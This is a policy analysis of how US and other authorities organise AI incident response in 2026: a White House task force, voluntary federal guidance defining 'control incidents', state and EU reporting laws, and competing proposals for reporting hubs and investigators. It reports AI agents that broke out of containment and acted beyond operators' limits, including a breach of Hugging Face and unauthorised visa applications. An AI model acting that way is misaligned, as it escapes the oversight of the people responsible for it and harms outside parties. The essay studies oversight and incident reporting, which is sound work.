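The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if the period began with Trump's announcement. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, counts instead from 15 October, when the Force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter. That would move the deadline to 12 February. At the meeting, the Force asked the president's science advisers for their own report on AI risk, to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses; and the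 control of AI models. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

In early December there was no public plan for what should follow the report. The 120-day deadline is for the report, and it is unclear whether the Force will close after delivering it. The UN's Ebola mission, by contrast, knew from the start that WHO would still be there to take over. CAISSI is the most obvious body to continue the Force's technical work, but nobody has announced a handover.

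CISA was missing from the Force's public line-up, although it has spent years building contacts with the companies that run power grids, banks and water systems. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that outside experts thought the Force could struggle to work with those companies without CISA. Geller had already raised the question of expertise and partnerships the day after the launch, in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026). CISA itself lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

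### From warnings to legal protection

After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Force told AI developers to report incidents immediately and remedy any harm quickly. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The Force put Michael in charge of designing a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and other problems to the government.

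The Force can't fine anyone who ignores such a warning, but Ferguson's FTC can take companies to court over unfair or deceptive practices. In mid-October the administration was presenting legal liability as its main way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

The Force met again on 12 November. Michael described progress on national standards for how developers should report safety incidents. Members also discussed how to let operators of critical infrastructure describe attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). The Force adopted no rule that day, but it recommended that federal agencies give companies at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if they report flaws and incidents voluntarily and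 in good faith. Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026) reports this, citing a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

Accounts of this recommendation differ on who would benefit. Emergent describes it as relief for AI companies and a reversal of the October warnings. The think tank's newsletter describes it as relief for companies affected by AI-driven attacks, and Constantin names banks, energy firms and emergency services. The second account is better supported, and if it is right, the recommendation did not reverse the warnings. A bank that reported an attack by a runaway agent would get some protection, but the agent's developer could still be liable for the damage.

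In early December the recommendation became a presidential memo, which gives agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports and ease companies' liability (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*). According to a Korean account (정, 2026, *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*), the memo also covers incidents that no law requires companies to disclose, and companies remain responsible for repairing the damage and preventing a repeat. The agencies' deadline falls about ten months after the Force is due to report. If the Force has closed by then, another office will have to make sure the agencies meet it.

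The memo is meant to extend the protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the main law that shields companies from some legal claims when they share details of cyber threats with each other or the government. The act expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed for a time in 2025, and in September 2026 Congress extended it only to 11 December. The act was days from expiring when the administration asked companies to share more.

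### The October practices

On 16 October, the day after the Force's first meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance on preventing and handling incidents when companies train or test agents. It lists ten practices in five stages, from preparation to reporting. Under the guidance, companies should give an agent access only to what its task needs, build ways to shut it down quickly, and assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in how their environment is set up. They should also run drills, keep evidence, tell the people affected and notify the government.

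The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break limits its operator set, either on the task or to keep humans in charge. The incident doesn't have to harm an outsider. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agencies don't treat the result as mainly a control incident, because somebody did instruct the agent. The visa applications and the Hugging Face breach both fit the definition well.

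A "near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not. Companies can report both near-misses and control incidents to NIST, the NSA and CISA. Near-misses are valuable to a body that guards against rare disasters because it can learn from them in the years between disasters.

The agencies ask each company to have its own system for scoring an incident's severity, and list a shared system as future work. For now, two companies could give similar events quite different ratings, which would make it hard to see whether the problem was growing.

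### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department had set up its AI task force by early November, when Dille (2026) reported on it in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. The task force coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI and is the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force.

The June order had already instructed the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Break-ins that nobody directed are harder to prosecute because the main US hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission. Fischer and Presta point out that when an AI system acts by itself, there may be no clearly responsible party. The task force is therefore better equipped to pursue a criminal who directs an agent than a developer who loses control of one.

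### What companies must report by law

No federal law clearly requires a US developer to report that its agent has escaped containment. The existing reporting duties come from three states and the European Union.

| Law | In force | Deadline | What a developer must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Critical safety incidents" |
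| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | Essentially the same |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours | Essentially the same |
| EU AI Act | August 2025 for general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | "Serious incidents" |

California's definition is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries that result when a developer loses control of a model, or when someone steals or tampers with one. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law limits to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

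According to GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting. That is unsurprising, since the breach injured nobody and presumably cost far less than a billion dollars. Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold. New York and Illinois require reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but they define incidents in essentially the same way, so their rules would probably not have produced any more reports about the 2026 break-ins.

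The October practices have the opposite weakness. They would cover nearly all of these incidents, and no company has to follow them.

European law is less clear. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The Hugging Face breach arguably caused none of these. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office anyway. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, which was the first enforcement test of these rules.

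### Who receives the reports

The AI Office is the best equipped of the official recipients. It is part of the European Commission and had more than 125 staff in 2025, though incidents are only a small part of their work. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. GovAI points out that EU law doesn't require an independent outside investigation, so one still depends on the company cooperating or the Commission choosing to have one.

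In California, reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to wildfires, floods and earthquakes. The agency is established and staffed around the clock, so a report will reach someone, but that person may not be able to judge a developer's account of how an agent escaped. SB 53 appropriated no money, so the state has to pay for any specialists from its ordinary budget. The state's attorney general, rather than the emergency office, can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

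New York will have a dedicated AI office inside its Department of Financial Services. The department pays for its supervision of banks and insurers largely by charging them, much as the FDIC does. If New York funds the AI office the same way, the office will depend less on legislators' attention than most of the bodies the federal government set up in 2026.

At the federal level, NIST, the NSA and CISA can receive voluntary reports, and Michael's system could add a fourth route. The Force has called for clearer reporting requirements with less duplication, which would help companies that now face several sets of rules. But merging the routes would not by itself make anyone responsible for investigating the reports.

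California's emergency office could go for years without receiving a report of an AI break-in if the state's threshold excludes even the Hugging Face breach. It would then have little reason to hire people who understand AI agents, and those it did hire would get almost no practice.

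## How far the lessons apply to AI incident response

The workload of California's emergency office will depend on how often AI systems fail and which failures count under the law. These two factors also determine which older institutions an AI incident-response body most resembles. It has the problems of a pandemic office if serious failures are rare, and is closer to a computer emergency response team if failures of all sizes are common.

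### Too few incidents or too many

AI incidents have been fairly common so far, and the break-ins of 2026 did little damage, as far as is known, so an investigator could have learned a lot from them with little harm to the public.

Failures that harm nobody are probably more common still. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews how nine dangerous US industries collect reports. It cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm, and an estimate that near misses can be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If a serious AI accident happened once in ten years, an incident response body would have about 30 harmless failures a year to study at the 300-to-1 ratio, or about eight at the hospital's ratio. Nobody knows the ratio for AI, but even eight a year would give staff some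 practice.

Frequent incidents might also hold politicians' attention. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI said its models had broken into Hugging Face, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act. The bill would set national rules on audits and incident reporting that vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill drew on an earlier one and reflected seven weeks of revision. Its sponsors therefore had a proposal ready when the policy window opened, much as Kingdon described.

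Eleven AI bills, including one on incident reporting, cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

People may also stop reacting to AI break-ins if they become common. The CERT Coordination Center stopped publishing its yearly count after 2003 because attacks on computers had become so frequent that the number meant little. Such a loss of interest would hurt a body that depends on political attention more than one with regular users. Security teams, for example, kept joining FIRST long after worms had stopped being front-page news.

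Serious reports can also get lost among a large number of others. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody has settled whether a failure that recurs across many copies of a model is one incident or many. It also cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A developer may not notice an agent's harmful action for months, as happened in Philadelphia, whereas a hurricane is hard to miss. The number of AI incidents a body learns about will therefore depend partly on how hard companies look for them.

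### A few companies with the money and the knowledge

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, puts the number of frontier AI developers at roughly five. These developers could easily pay for a reporting body. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, estimated that a national hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year, or $2 million to $5 million for each of the five developers if they split it equally.

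With so few payers, each has leverage. If five companies pay equal shares and one stops, the body loses a fifth of its income, so the fee would have to be compulsory, as it is for FDIC-insured banks.

Dependence on companies for information is harder to fix. CNAS (2025), a Washington security think tank, found that expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government was trying to catch up. A bank examiner knows roughly what healthy accounts look like, but an official reading the log of an escaped agent may need an explanation from the developer, who may be at fault.

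Nuclear utilities shared a fear of accidents, and most had local monopolies, so they lost little by admitting faults to each other. AI developers may have a similar fear, but they are rivals, and Wei and Heim expect competition to discourage voluntary reports.

In March 2025, six developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, agreed through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. Elon Musk's xAI was not among the six. The Forum's account of the agreement, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, reports that the first year led to concrete safety improvements, but sharing information is much less demanding than INPO's inspections and grades.

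Even with full cooperation, the largest developers would miss some incidents, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where its developer can't see what it does. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, describe a University of Toronto demonstration that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. They want reporting duties to cover everyone who supplies or runs an AI system, and to depend on what the system can do rather than on the computing power used to train it. Such rules would fit the hazard better, but they would also create paperwork for many small firms, which the FRONTIER Act's tiers are meant to avoid.

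### Rules that can change, and who changes them

AI also changes faster than reactors or oil tankers. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of incident categories written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Such a scheme would now put most incidents under "other".

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain a less obvious problem with the state laws. When a failure hurts nobody, whether a company must report it depends on hard questions about deception and catastrophic risk. Answering them may take a full investigation, which the report was supposed to start. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency adjust the definition of a reportable incident by rule, and drop types of event once it understands them well.

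The power to adjust an institution's rules can also be used to redirect it. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says the main federal AI centre lacks a statute and proper funding. It also accuses the Biden administration of trying to impose diversity initiatives on similar institutions, and warns that a later administration will try again. Opponents of the Trump administration could make the same complaint about its changes to the centre's mission.

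The Frontier Model Forum warns that institutions taking shape now will be hard to revise if a major incident forces hurried decisions. This is a reason not to set detailed rules too early, but founders who wait for an incident will have to write the rules in the same hurry. A reasonable compromise would be for Congress to set the central duty in law, such as investigating cases in which AI systems escape their operators' control, and let the agency decide which events must be reported. FEMA's 2006 law protects the agency's functions in a similar way, though it didn't stop FEMA from losing thousands of staff.

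### Current proposals

The Federation of American Scientists' hub borrows from aviation. American pilots and other aviation workers can report mistakes to a system that NASA runs for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes the names, and with some exceptions the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone. According to Wei and Heim, the system received more than two million reports between 1975 and 2023, or about 42,000 a year.

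Croxton and colleagues wanted NIST to run a hub for AI incident reports, as NASA does for aviation, because NIST sets standards but doesn't enforce rules. Reporting would be voluntary, and a statute would guarantee the hub's existence. Contributors could get earlier or fuller access to the data, which would give them a reason to defend the hub.

A copy of the aviation system can easily fail. The railways got one, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part, and some of those later left because they thought it ineffective.

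GovAI's September 2026 brief, by Zaheed Kara, relies less on goodwill. It would require companies to preserve specified data and to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Investigators would need more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever was running it. Independent investigators would examine serious cases. Developers would then have to plan repairs, and someone would check that the work was done and share the lessons with other companies. The brief also proposes trials of safe harbours, which shield a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly.

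CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a similar system, with mandatory and voluntary reporting, a way for the public to report incidents, and an independent investigation agency. The case for independence also draws on aviation, where airlines, regulators and accident investigators are separate. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues that without this separation, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them.

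Other proposals focus on staffing. The Brennan Center, a liberal legal institute, objects that the June executive order doesn't explain how agencies will find the staff to test advanced models. The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) urges the government to start rebuilding its expertise now. The Institute for Security and Technology adds a practical reason in its comments on a plan for compulsory pre-release testing. Under that plan, a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline, so a short-staffed agency would in effect let models through untested.

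The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) notes that most of the people needed in an AI crisis work outside government. It sorts them into eight kinds of expert, so that agencies can list which they have and which they would have to call in. Exercises could then test the list. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, already runs tabletop exercises on AI failures and thinks few organisations are ready for such failures.

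Another proposal, from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is for an existing agency, CISA, to lead on cyber threats to the AI industry (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, predicted a bureaucratic turf war over any such role. CISA's condition is another obstacle, since former officials and industry leaders quoted in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) fear it can no longer help banks and utilities prepare.

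The table matches these proposals to the older features they rely on, with a case in which each feature fell short.

| Proposal | Feature it relies on | Where that feature fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary hub at NIST (Croxton and colleagues) | Confidential reports to a body that can't punish | Railways, where few companies joined |
| Mandatory near-miss reports (GovAI) | Regular work between disasters | Davis-Besse, where nobody acted on earlier warnings |
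| Independent investigators (GovAI, CSET) | Separation from the regulator | Chemical Safety Board, reduced to one member |
| Follow-up of fixes (GovAI) | Acting on what exercises and accidents reveal | Hurricane Pam, where the plan stayed unfinished |
| Lists of outside experts (Institute for Law & AI) | Temporary teams that form quickly | UN Ebola mission, which had no such list |
| CISA as lead agency (Johnson) | An established body with daily users | FEMA inside a department with other priorities |

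### Near misses, liability and capture

GovAI and the Frontier Model Forum disagree most directly about near misses. The Forum wants near-miss reporting to be voluntary, because broad mandatory definitions would produce so many reports that officials would miss the important ones. Its members would have to write those reports, so they have an interest in avoiding a mandate. But the concern is reasonable, and near-miss reporting in other industries is usually voluntary. However, the voluntary approach left outsiders to discover some of the 2026 breakouts.

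Companies have had a voluntary federal channel for reporting near misses since October 2026, so it is now possible to check who is right. If journalists and victims keep revealing failures that the companies knew about and never reported, the voluntary approach isn't working.

Liability is a harder problem. Hoefer points out that a candid report is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer. A safe harbour encourages candour, but the Institute for Security and Technology argues against a blanket one because liability for severe harm gives the other obligations force. There is some evidence that compulsory disclosure changes behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a study finding that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by about 10%.

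Wei and Heim found that a single system rarely manages both to learn from failures and to punish them. These aims conflict less if a government pursues them separately. It could protect reports of near misses, which have no victims to compensate, and leave companies fully liable when someone is hurt.

Capture is a danger in either channel. The FAA's voluntary programmes depend on a close relationship with airlines, and a similar relationship with a few very rich AI companies could leave the agency reluctant to criticise them. Matias and Zhang ask for strong standards on documenting conflicts of interest. Such standards would matter most where the body borrows experts from the companies it investigates, as INPO does from its members.

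### An illustration: two designs through a bad few years

The two bodies below and their figures are invented. The first resembles the Super Intelligence Force, which Gold says met officially eleven days after Trump announced it. The second combines several current proposals.

| | White House task force | Statutory office |
|---|---|---|
| Created by | President's order | Act of Congress |
| Time to start | Two weeks | 18 months |
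| People | 30 on loan, leaders with other jobs | 80 permanent staff |
| Yearly money | None of its own | $20 million in compulsory fees, $5 million from Congress |
| Regular work | One report, due after 120 days | 200 near-miss reports and two exercises a year |

The office's biggest drawback is that it won't exist for nearly the first year and a half, leaving only the task force. The delay could easily be longer, as it was for the Chemical Safety Board.

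Suppose two years pass without a major incident after both start running. The task force has delivered its report, and its leaders have gone back to their main jobs. Probably only the report, some contacts and perhaps an address for incident reports remain. The evidence for this is fairly good, though it comes from a few American cases such as the cyber board and the White House health units.

The office has handled about 400 near misses, or four a week, and held four exercises. Its staff should still be competent, but the evidence for this is weaker, because INPO and the FDIC are well known partly for having survived. The companies have spent time reporting the near misses, none of which hurt anyone. Some of the office's categories are already out of date, and changing them by rule takes months, whereas a task force could change its questions in an afternoon.

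Then a president from the other party takes office. The task force almost certainly ends or gets a new name and new leaders, since that takes only the president's signature. This is the best-supported step, because both the agency statistics and the recent cases point to it. The office still exists in law, but the president may leave its top post empty. Its 80 career employees are harder to remove than the few people in the White House pandemic office, and a rule that names a career deputy as acting head would help. It is uncertain whether they could do much under a hostile president. The office's protection also has a drawback for voters, because a president elected to change AI policy would need Congress to reshape the office even if it was working badly.

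If the next Congress cuts spending on this kind of work by 40%, the office loses $2 million of its $25 million budget, or 8%. If a task force still exists, the departments that lent it staff will want them back. FEMA expected its borrowed staff to fall by 60% between 2025 and 2026, and the same drop would reduce a staff of 30 to 12. The office fares better mainly because fees supply most of its budget, but this protects it only if the law lets it spend them without a yearly vote. Relying on fees also makes the office dependent on the fortunes of a few companies and takes away one of Congress's easiest ways to discipline it.

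If an AI agent that nobody directed shut down hospital computer systems in several states, the president could form a new task force within days. Its leaders could give orders to whole departments, which the existing office can't do. But the task force would have to find experts and ask the developer for logs that might no longer exist. The office already has experts, knows whom to call at each company, and can check whether earlier near misses looked similar.

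The office should do best at incident response, but the evidence is weakest there. No AI body of either kind has been through a serious incident. Older bodies with steady funding and practice have handled some emergencies well and missed others. A file of 400 near misses is also little help if the incident involves a kind of agent that didn't exist when companies reported them.

The president could also use both, with a task force that gives orders for a few months and borrows the office's staff and records. The government would regain much of the speed it gave up, provided someone had decided beforehand whether the task force or the office was in charge.
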